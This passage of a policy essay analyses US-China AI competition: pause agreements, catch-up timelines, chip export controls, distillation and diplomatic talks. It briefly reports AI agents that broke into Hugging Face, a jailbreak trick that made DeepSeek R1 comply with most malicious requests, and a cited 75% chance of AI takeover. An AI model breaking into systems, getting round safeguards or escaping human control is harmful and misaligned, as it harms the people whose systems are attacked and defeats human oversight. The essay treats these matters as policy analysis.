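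Stafford and Trager find that such bargains can hold even when neither country can fully observe the other. Small-scale cheating does the leader little harm, and large-scale cheating would require a follower to hire people and buy equipment, which others would probably notice. They cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent, under which nuclear powers share civilian technology with countries that give up the bomb. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, though alliances with nuclear powers also help explain this.

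The model supports the idea that an agreement can work without perfect verification, but under its agreement the leader continues toward transformative AI with one fewer rival, rather than both countries pausing. The leader could use its safer position to slow down, but the agreement doesn't require it to. The model also includes only two countries, so it doesn't cover small groups that obtain the technology later.

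AI knowledge is also harder to divide into safe and dangerous kinds than nuclear knowledge. A more efficient training method helps with both medical models and dangerous ones, and sharing it would speed up the fall in compute needs that makes verification difficult. Some critics believe that civilian assistance helped weapons spread even in the nuclear case. A leader would do better to share finished services, or methods that make models safer without making them more capable.

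### Who has to catch up fast, and who slowly

The case for an agreement holds only if countries with a lot of compute catch up quickly and groups with little compute catch up slowly. If those countries were slow, the leader could pause alone for long enough. An agreement also couldn't contain the smaller groups if they caught up quickly.

Both can be true at once. As training gets cheaper, the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe reaches those with the most compute first. If a follower has n times less compute than the leader used, and compute needs fall r-fold a year, the follower can reach the same capability after

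ln n / ln r years.

Suppose the leader used 8,000 H100s for a year. Parrack estimates that a leading Chinese company has about 3.5 times less compute than an American one. A group with 16 H100s has 1/500 as many chips as the leader used. The table shows how long each would take to catch up if its supply of chips didn't grow.

| Yearly fall in compute needs | Chinese company | Group with 16 H100s | Time between them |
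|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3.1 years | 15.3 years | 12.2 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 years | 5.7 years | 4.5 years |
| 10-fold | 0.5 years | 2.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 20-fold | 0.4 years | 2.1 years | 1.7 years |

However fast compute needs fall, the small group takes about five times as long as the Chinese company to catch up. China can therefore catch up quickly while small groups catch up slowly, but the faster China catches up by this route, the less time remains before small groups do too. If compute needs fall three- to tenfold a year, an agreement is both necessary and enforceable for about two to four and a half years. Effective limits on research could extend this period to a decade or more.

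That period begins when someone first reaches the capability, which is another reason to stop before then. It would last longer for capabilities that need more compute. If the leader had used 10²⁷ FLOP, a small group would need two more years at a threefold rate, or one more at a tenfold rate. The group would also need longer if the best methods work well only at large scale, and less time if it bought more chips or if AI sped up research.

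Many organizations fall between the two cases. A group with 1,000 H100s, which cost about $31 million in 2025, would catch up in 1.9 years at a threefold rate and in under a year at a tenfold rate. An agreement between only the United States and China would therefore soon need to include many other countries. This fits MIRI's estimate that such a deal would last a couple of years.

None of these delays applies once a dangerous model's parameters are public, because a group that downloads the model can skip the training. The best open-weight models are only about half a year behind the frontier. If models at that level were already dangerous, a ceiling at today's frontier would leave inspectors little to protect. The ceiling would work only if the danger begins above it and nobody publishes or steals a model that exceeds it.

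## Keeping a wide lead instead

Supporters of a wide lead would slow China down without its consent, whereas supporters of an agreement hope to persuade it to slow down together with the United States. In the first group's view, Chinese companies keep up because they can buy, rent or smuggle American chips, train on the outputs of American models, and pick up or steal American secrets. If the United States and its allies stopped all of this, the lead would grow until premise 2 was false. The leader could then spend months on safety without being overtaken, and could set terms.

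### From chip controls to two scenarios for 2028

The idea became American policy in September 2022. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips was no longer enough, and the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible." Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extended the argument to superintelligence in the essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought American labs guarded their secrets so badly that they were in effect handing them to China. He argued that a lead of a year or two, instead of a month or two, would let the United States slow down for safety at the most dangerous point.

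Anthropic has since argued for a wide lead too. Its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, repeated Sullivan's phrase to a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) and called chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor that Washington could control. The company's *2028* paper, published in May 2026, describes two possible futures.

In the first scenario, the United States has tightened its controls and disrupted distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China cannot match a breakthrough America makes in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies write the rules for AI, and China has more reason to cooperate.

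In the second scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are a few months behind, much as they are now. China benefits more from them than the United States does from its slightly better ones, because it adopts AI faster in its economy and army. It also sells cheap models and data centers around the world, and its hackers have reached further into other countries' infrastructure.

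The case for the first future rests on compute. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study estimates that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry. Parrack puts the current ratio at nine, so if the two estimates are comparable, tighter controls would widen the lead fairly little. On these figures, controls matter more for protecting the existing lead, since the Institute for Progress calculated that sales of advanced chips could cut it to twofold.

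Anthropic wants Washington to spend more on enforcement and close the loopholes for smuggled chips, foreign data centers and chipmaking equipment. It wants a law stating that unauthorized distillation is illegal, and it wants American labs to be free to share information about the practice. It also wants the government to promote exports of American AI, which would win influence and customers but wouldn't slow Chinese research directly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards.

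### How wide the lead could get

The formula for a follower's speed, h + kG, gives a rough idea of what denial could achieve. Losing chips mainly lowers h, the follower's own progress, while an end to distillation and theft lowers k, the rate at which it copies across a gap of G points. If the leader gains 14 points a year, the gap settles where the follower gains 14 as well, which is at

G = (14 − h) / k points.

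If the leader then stops, the follower draws level after

ln(14 / h) / k years.

The table starts from a follower that gets half its speed from the leader (h = 7 and k = 1).

| What denial achieves | Lead once it settles | Time to draw level if the leader then stops |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 months | 8 months |
| Halves the follower's own progress | 9 months | 17 months |
| Halves copying | 12 months | 17 months |
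| Halves both | 18 months | 33 months |

These numbers are invented, but they support the strategy's central claim. Halving both would produce a lead in the middle of Anthropic's range. A pause of nearly three years would cover the extra year or two that Amodei wants, but not Lifland's "many years."

The lead would take time to build. If the United States halved both at the start of 2027, a steady gap of seven points would become a 12-month lead in the middle of 2028. The 12-point gap measured in November would become one in about six months, but that gap may be a temporary high. Meanwhile the leader would have to keep going at full speed, and would gain between 7 and 19 points. Nineteen points is the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Amodei worried in September that dangerous groups of agents could be 6 to 12 months away, so they might appear before the lead reached 12 months.

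A country doesn't have to wait for a wide lead before slowing down, though. If it halved both h and k and stopped immediately, with a gap of seven points, the follower would need 17 months to catch up instead of eight. Amodei's September essay combines the two policies in this way. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, summarizes the essay's rule in *The Race to What?* (2026) as saying that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects.

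### Chips and the machines that make them

The US government keeps Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China but decides case by case on the H200, which is one generation older. In November 2026 a House committee published records of these decisions. The Commerce Department had approved licenses for 879,868 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that companies had asked to send, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). It is unclear how many arrived. If most did, legal sales may have brought in about as many chips as smuggling, which Scher and colleagues estimate at 100,000 to 1 million H100s.

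Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that smugglers had taken computers containing the company's chips into China. He blamed "our customers' customers' customer." The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) also reports that Nvidia had trouble checking shipments to Megaspeed, a buyer based in Singapore. Computers for data centers often sat in boxes for weeks or months, and Huang said Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look in all of them. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed but has found no proof that it smuggled chips. The Justice Department is investigating. Treaty inspectors trying to count chips would face the same difficulty.

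Other cases suggest a large trade. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. That sum would buy up to 80,000 H100s at 2025 prices. Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models in Southeast Asian data centers. American law permits this because it regulates the sale of chips, not their remote use.

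Three bills before Congress address these gaps. The terms come from Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

| Bill | Main terms | Route it would restrict |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restricts remote use of advanced chips abroad, and gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for others | Licensed sales and foreign data centers |
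| Chip Security Act | Tells the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Smuggling |
| MATCH Act | Restricts the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and gives allies 150 days to adopt matching rules | China's own chip production |

None of the three bills was law in early December. In July, lawmakers moved to add them to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bills for the first time on December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval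 the plan needed and that negotiators expected to release the full text within days. Negotiators had already softened the MATCH Act to let ASML keep servicing restricted machines in China with American permission. A similar measure, the Gain AI Act, was dropped from last year's defense bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

The ban on Blackwell sales would mostly write existing policy into law. The limits on remote use might matter more, because they would affect Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the best-funded Chinese developers. The MATCH Act would work slowly, since machines already in China would keep running until they needed service, so it matters more for a lead that has to last several years. The Chip Security Act would be useful even to people who reject the wide-lead strategy, because an international agreement would also need records of where chips are.

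Some of the best evidence that the controls hurt Chinese companies comes from their own executives, who blame a shortage of compute for their lag. One told an interviewer that the effect of getting American chips would be "huge, really huge." But China's lag on Epoch's index shrank between December 2025 and July 2026, while controls were in force, and it has shown no lasting increase since 2023.

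Chhabra told senators to ask where the United States would be in the competition without the controls. That is the right comparison, but nobody can observe it. Without the controls, China might well have caught up by now. But the record does not show the controls producing a lead of a year or more, though supporters can reply that Washington has never enforced them properly.

### Distillation and theft

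Companies have done more against distillation than Congress has. The White House issued its memorandum in April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill on the subject. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve any company whose majority owners are based in China, wherever that company operates. In July 2026, Chhabra said Anthropic was shutting down accounts involved in distillation "on the order of millions of accounts per week." In February, it traced about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese companies. The two counts may cover different things, but millions of closures a week suggest that distillers can replace accounts very cheaply.

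Chhabra also said the American lead was six to nine months on average and could have been 12 to 18 months if Chinese companies had not distilled American models, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026).

He gave no calculation, and his employer wants stricter rules, but a rough calculation gives a similar answer. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a lab use several times less compute. If "several" means three to five, and the effective size of training runs doubles every 3.6 months, the saving is equivalent to six to eight months. Both estimates assume that Chinese labs would find no substitute for distillation, so the true figure is probably lower.

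Theft gets less attention in these plans than it deserves. None of the three chip bills addresses it, and neither do the main requests in *2028*. Amodei's policy essay does call for a law requiring strong security for model parameters, regular attempts to break in as a test, and cooperation with the government against serious attackers. Aschenbrenner was right to treat security as urgent, because the wider the lead, the more a thief gains. If China stole the best American model while six months behind, it would erase a six-month lead, but after years of successful export controls the same theft could erase an 18-month lead.

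### Whether the lead would leak away

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that speeding up can speed up competitors too instead of leaving them behind. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, whose release showed rivals where to direct their research even though OpenAI kept its methods quiet. Google had lost a lead in a similar way after it published the transformer's design in 2017 and OpenAI used it to move ahead.

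Anthropic answers that better methods are no substitute for compute, because a company with more chips gains more from each idea, whoever had it first. This advantage should grow as AI systems do more of the research. Both arguments fit the formula. Leaks explain why a follower speeds up when the gap widens, and shortages of compute explain why the gap settles above zero.

Arbel and Tokson accept that some technological leads last. The United States has kept its lead in stealth aircraft for decades, and ASML still has no rival in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the smallest features on chips. Such leads depend on factories, huge investments and skills that people learn only by doing the work. Their objection, which is strong against a lead in models, is therefore much weaker against a lead in chips.

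China's biggest advantage in hardware is electricity. According to Chhabra, it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. The best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones at the end of 2025. A country with plenty of power can make up for weaker chips by running more of them, but China would need to make far more than it does now. If Huawei's output really is 4% of Nvidia's and falling, electricity will not be China's main constraint for some years.

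Since 2023, the United States has had a long lead in compute but only a short lead in models. To turn its compute lead into a long lead in models, it would have to stop Chinese companies from renting chips and copying models, as well as from buying chips. And if CEPA is right that export controls can hold China back for only a few years, a strategy that relies on the hardware lead will work only for a limited time.

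### How China might respond

A wide lead could be dangerous even if it were achievable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues this in terms of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research and advocacy group Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would do nothing while a rival approached superintelligence, because it would fear domination if the rival succeeded and catastrophe if the rival lost control of the system.

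The threatened country could start by spying, then secretly tamper with training or attack a data center's power and cooling, and bomb the site as a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already exists in a basic form. They want governments to make it more stable by explaining which projects would provoke an attack and by building data centers far from cities. The paper supports controls on chips, mainly to keep them from terrorists and rogue states, and favors more chip production in America. But it opposes a bid for monopoly, such as a secret American crash program to reach superintelligence first.

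A lead of 12 to 24 months might look like such a bid. Amodei compares a country with powerful AI facing a rival three years behind to "World War II Marines facing an army of medieval swordsmen." If Beijing believes this too, it has a strong reason to act before the gap gets that wide. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act, and cites a 2025 report that warned of a move against Taiwan or an attack on American AI projects. Export controls also weaken one reason for restraint, because China loses less from a war that destroys Taiwan's chip factories if it already can't buy their best chips.

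Supporters of the strategy think a large lead would deter aggression, and they have some reason to doubt that China would attack. A cyberattack might delay a training run by only weeks and would invite retaliation. Bombing a data center in the United States would mean war with a nuclear power. China also couldn't easily tell which training run was decisive. Arbel and Tokson, who share the fear of a preemptive strike, point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an AI could attack. If Chinese leaders trust those weapons to survive, they have less need to strike first. But the lead would then also give Washington less power over them than Amodei's comparison implies.

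China is more likely to race harder than to start a war. It is hard to say how much of that effort the controls would cause, because Beijing launched its big chip programs years before 2022. *Racing to the Precipice* shows how hostility can cancel the benefit of a wider lead. In its formula p = Δ/e, doubling the lead Δ allows twice the precautions p, but if enmity e also doubles, from 0.5 to 1, precautions stay the same.

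### Who would spend the lead on safety

That formula also contains the best argument for a wide lead. A team that is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead. *2028* argues that a close race pushes companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments afraid to regulate.

A wide national lead would not remove competition between American companies. If Anthropic is 18 months ahead of every Chinese company but one month ahead of OpenAI, the lead that limits its precautions (Δ) is one month. Using the national lead for precautions would still require a law or an agreement between the companies.

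The United States had a wide lead in late 2022, when some experts thought it was three years or more ahead of China, but American companies spent the following years racing one another. Amodei's view that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about safety is a partial defense of this racing. But the companies did not know how soon China would catch up, and they showed little sign of saving the lead for later.

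Statements by American politicians give further reason for doubt. The White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race," and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Arbel and Tokson collect similar statements from both parties. Officials who see AI as a race without an end might not relax once the lead reached 18 months, since they could always argue for a lead of 24.

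Even *2028* does not describe anyone using up the lead to slow down. In its good scenario the lead is still growing in 2028, so American companies have not slowed down by much. The paper says the lead would give "breathing room" for setting rules, but it also proposes using the lead to deter aggression and win concessions from Beijing. A pause would shrink the lead available for those purposes. If Washington insisted on staying a year ahead for military reasons, an 18-month lead would leave six months for safety.

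Amodei's later essays are more specific, proposing waiting periods and limits in law. Anthropic also postponed its next pretraining run soon after the American lead had widened to 12 points. This is some evidence that a company will give up part of a lead, although the six-week delay was a small part of a ten-month lead. A law passed before the lead widened would be much better evidence, because it would commit companies and officials who might later prefer to keep going.

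### Winning with a system nobody controls

Arbel and Tokson call racing to build superintelligence before anyone can align it "a race toward a brick wall." Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's September essay, which warns that AI may escape human control but treats it as an obedient weapon when discussing China. A lead is worth having only if the leader can control what it builds, because otherwise arriving first just brings the disaster sooner.

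Amodei replies that a Chinese lead would be worse in both cases. In a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei predicts that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are working to avoid. If they got through safely, he predicts, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He also fears that AI could make repression permanent. Dictators have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and powerful AI could do that work instead.

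Some evidence supports the first part of this reply. By 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. CAISI found that one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But these results concern openness and misuse. They provide little evidence about whether a lab could control a much stronger system, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were American.

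The military part is plausible but depends on more than models. Bauschard points out that somebody has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the soldiers before an AI-driven drone can fight. These needs make a Chinese lead more worrying. Chhabra estimates that China's manufacturing and defense industries are more than twice the size of America's, so China could turn equally good models into more weapons.

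How much it matters who leads depends on the chance that the leader keeps control of its AI. The AI Futures Project gives an illustrative 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development runs at full speed. At that figure, the leader's nationality would matter in only one future out of four, and racing to stay ahead would be very hard to defend. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risk very small. If so, the leader's nationality would matter in almost every future. People on either side could support limits on China's chips, because those limits slow Chinese development without requiring American companies to speed up.

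## Whether the United States and China would agree

Export controls can slow China without its consent, but an agreement needs both governments to sign. So far neither has publicly offered to limit how fast it develops AI. Each government's willingness to do so depends largely on how dangerous it thinks racing is and how far it trusts the other to stop.

### Two games

Suppose each country either races or holds back. A country that races while its rival holds back scores 4, and the rival scores 1. Each scores 2 if both race and 3 if both hold back. The numbers are invented. In each cell of the table, the American score comes first.

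| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is the same prisoner's dilemma that Axios described among the AI labs. Each country scores one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 2 each, instead of the 3 each would score if neither raced. Promises don't help, because each side gains by breaking them.

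The table assumes that the winner controls what it builds. Suppose instead that if anyone races, there is a probability q that people lose control of AI and both countries score 0. Every score except the two 3s then shrinks by a factor of 1 − q. With q at 50%, the table becomes:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Each country now does best by matching the other. If China holds back, the United States scores 3 by also holding back and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States still prefers to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will hold back if it is sure enough that the other will. With these scores, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once q passes 25%.

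Fear alone doesn't produce an agreement, since two countries that expect each other to race will still race. Let t be the chance, in one country's estimate, that the other really holds back. Holding back has the higher expected score when

t > (1 − q) / 3q.

A government that puts q at 30% needs to be 78% sure that its rival will comply. The required confidence falls to 33% if q is 50%, and to 11% if q is 75%, the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure for development at full speed. Evidence of danger can therefore partly make up for weak verification. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, argues that the two governments can talk seriously about pacing without trusting each other, as long as both understand how severe the risk is. That seems right for talks, but a binding limit would require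 each government to have some confidence that the other was complying.

In the second table, the risk is also no lower when one country races than when both do. If the risk were instead 50% with one racer and 80% with two, a country whose rival races would score 0.5 by holding back and 0.4 by racing. It should then hold back whatever the rival does. The case for stopping alone depends on something like this being true.

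### Each side fears the other's AI

A government also has to believe that its own AI is dangerous. The Center for American Progress suspects that the Chinese Communist Party thinks its own labs are under control, and mainly fears that competitors and investors will pressure an American lab into releasing an uncontrollable model too soon. If so, Beijing would still expect to score 4 by racing while the United States held back. It would welcome a slowdown by American companies but would remain in the prisoner's dilemma.

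Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, said in November that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The Center for American Progress wants the United States to brief Chinese officials on how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and to take their questions. The briefing could backfire if Beijing concluded only that American labs were careless. To make an agreement more likely, it would have to convince Chinese officials that their own companies' models could behave the same way. They have some reason to believe this. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, reports that Chinese labs use similar methods and that many lack the computing power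 for extensive safety training.

The release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos worried the U.S. and Chinese governments enough that they discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Before that, the Trump administration had shown little interest in continuing the dialogue that President Biden's officials had begun. The shared alarm led to more talks but not to limits on AI.

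### How the gap affects the terms

A leader that is far ahead expects to win a race, so it has less to gain from a freeze. Suppose a large lead raises its score for mutual racing from 2 to 3, before allowing for q. With q at 50%, it would need to be 50% sure, instead of 33%, that China would hold back. The leader can also slow down alone for a while, which makes an agreement less urgent.

A follower that is far behind may object to a freeze because it would be stuck in second place. If a freeze is worth only 2 to the follower instead of 3, it does better by racing alone unless it thinks q is above 50%. It might still sign if it expected to lose the race badly, but it would ask for better terms first.

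The follower would do best with a shared ceiling at or above the leader's level, which would let it catch up before stopping. The leader would rather freeze both countries where they stand. With the United States 12 points ahead on Epoch's index, the two deals differ by about ten months of Chinese progress. If the countries were level, the two deals would be the same, so the terms are easier to balance when the countries are close.

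A narrow American lead also makes it more dangerous for the United States to miss cheating. At 14 points a year, a secret Chinese project that broke a freeze would need about ten months to close a 12-point gap but only seven weeks to close a two-point gap, and inspectors could easily miss it for seven weeks. China has no lead to protect it, whatever the size of the gap, and any American cheating would put it further behind. It therefore has at least as much reason as the United States to want strong verification.

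A moderate gap may suit an agreement best, as it did in Stafford and Trager's example. But their bargain let the leader keep advancing, so the result may not apply to a freeze. Nobody knows, either, how many points on Epoch's index would count as moderate.

The gap can also change faster than governments negotiate. The American lead in points more than doubled between July and November, so a freeze that Beijing might have considered in July would have looked much worse by November.

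### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The declaration recognized the risks of advanced AI and called for cooperation, but it was a political statement and did not require the signatories to limit anything. That month the United States and China also agreed to hold their own talks on AI.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. According to the Chinese account on gov.cn, Beijing supported the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's team included political and foreign policy officials. Tarun Chhabra, then a White House official and now at Anthropic, was one of the two leaders of the American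 delegation. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington treated them as a specialized way to manage security risks.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the results of the 2024 Geneva talks modest. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks of September 2026, still called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of US president.

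Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi came to Washington in September, they named the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the working-level contacts might make relations more durable.

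Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The two governments' accounts of the autumn meetings differ in places.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange, as announced in September | By November | In November |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Military AI, at Shenzhen | Humans must take part in major military decisions | Not mentioned |
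| AI safety, at Shenzhen | Exchange of testing methods expected beforehand | More coordination on risks, and AI always under human control |
| Limit on developing AI | None | None |

The report of the military pledge comes from Bessent, who described it on television the day after the meeting. The pledge does not appear in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) or in 杨 and 王's longer Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026). Beijing may well accept the pledge, since it resembles the one made in Lima and Xi's remarks about human control. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. It would also be hard to enforce, because only one side has described it.

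The longer Chinese account adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence," and that both sides agreed to write an action plan for a stable relationship, which might eventually include commitments on AI. The progress of the AI dialogue is less clear. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* reports that on October 8, China's Foreign Ministry would not say when the dialogue would hold its first meeting and told a reporter to ask the responsible department. The Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not mention a session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

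The United States and China have not agreed to any limits on AI development, as far as the published texts show. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) also reports that their dialogue contains no commitment to slow down.

The incident channel could still be useful. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, warns that mistrustful governments could easily mistake a cyber incident caused by AI for deliberate escalation. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* cites a long-running agreement on military safety at sea as evidence that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. Reports of serious incidents would also give each government better evidence about q.

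Wider efforts have not produced limits either. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His appeal fits Beijing's stated preference for the UN, but it does not bind any government.

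### What Beijing has said it wants

In July, Xi launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Its 29 founding members include Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, but no major Western democracy. Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years and called open-source AI a "historic opportunity." He also urged countries to take the risks of AI seriously and keep it under human control. Hajdari described the organization as a rival to the Western-led summits and saw no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down.

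China's Foreign Ministry has taken a similar position. In Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), a spokesman stressed the central role of the UN and said China was ready to keep talking to the United States about AI.

Chinese officials object more strongly to American alliances and export controls. Beijing called Amodei's September plan, which combined a slowdown with chip controls, a Cold War script. On November 16, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. The ministry replied that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to 曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. In these statements, officials attack containment but do not rule out a joint slowdown. However, officials who think Washington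 uses chip controls to hold China back will distrust a slowdown proposed by people who also support those controls.

The nearest thing to a Chinese offer is a post that the state broadcaster CCTV published around the start of September, which many observers read as Beijing's conditions for the talks. The Center for American Progress quotes the two main conditions: the governments must separate real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and the United States must show that any rules also bind its own companies. The post also raised "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm. Those measures are far from a ceiling on development, and a broadcaster's post does not commit the government.

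The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already met most of the second condition. It points to state investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that will require outside audits from 2028. That seems generous, because CCTV wanted the federal government to investigate companies such as Anthropic before asking China to restrict anything. Beijing's concern about American rules appears genuine, though. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters, in an article carried by ThePrint, that the Chinese side had asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. China already requires models to pass government safety and content reviews before release.

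Chinese experts tend to recommend starting with something smaller than a slowdown. Tsinghua CISS suggests first preventing non-state groups from misusing AI, such as for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Both governments want this, and neither would have to give the other an advantage. Bessent previewed a similar agenda in August. But stopping such groups would eventually mean restricting powerful open-weight models, which Chinese companies publish and Xi has praised. Some experts read Xi's July speech as a hint that Beijing might accept such restrictions if the models caused security problems.

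An AI governance center at Fudan University in Shanghai calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising (Fudan CGAIG, 2026). That may be true of cooperation in general, but no Chinese official has publicly endorsed pacing.

### Why Washington resists limits

On September 13, a day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins." He accepted that some guardrails might be needed, but said "negative forces" were warning about "things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also argued that winning would help deal with the risks.

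Bessent had given a different reason five days earlier. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

These objections need different answers. Trump's objection implies that q is close to zero, in which case the United States should race even if China stopped. Bessent's objection is about t, the chance that China would hold back, and a Chinese commitment that Washington could check would partly answer it. But that commitment would not persuade someone who thinks the dangers are imaginary. After the September summit, Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

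Bessent's claim about China is also untested. Before the September talks, the United States reportedly proposed an alert system and suggested that labs in both countries police themselves against AI-linked cyberattacks. Neither proposal would have tested whether China would accept a joint slowdown.

The administration has acted as if the danger were greater than Trump says. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration has built a secret system that amounts to licensing for frontier models. The administration used export controls to keep Claude Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks, and it got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. These steps delay releases without slowing research, and the system exempts Chinese open-weight models. Still, the steps suggest that officials will restrict American companies when a particular model frightens them.

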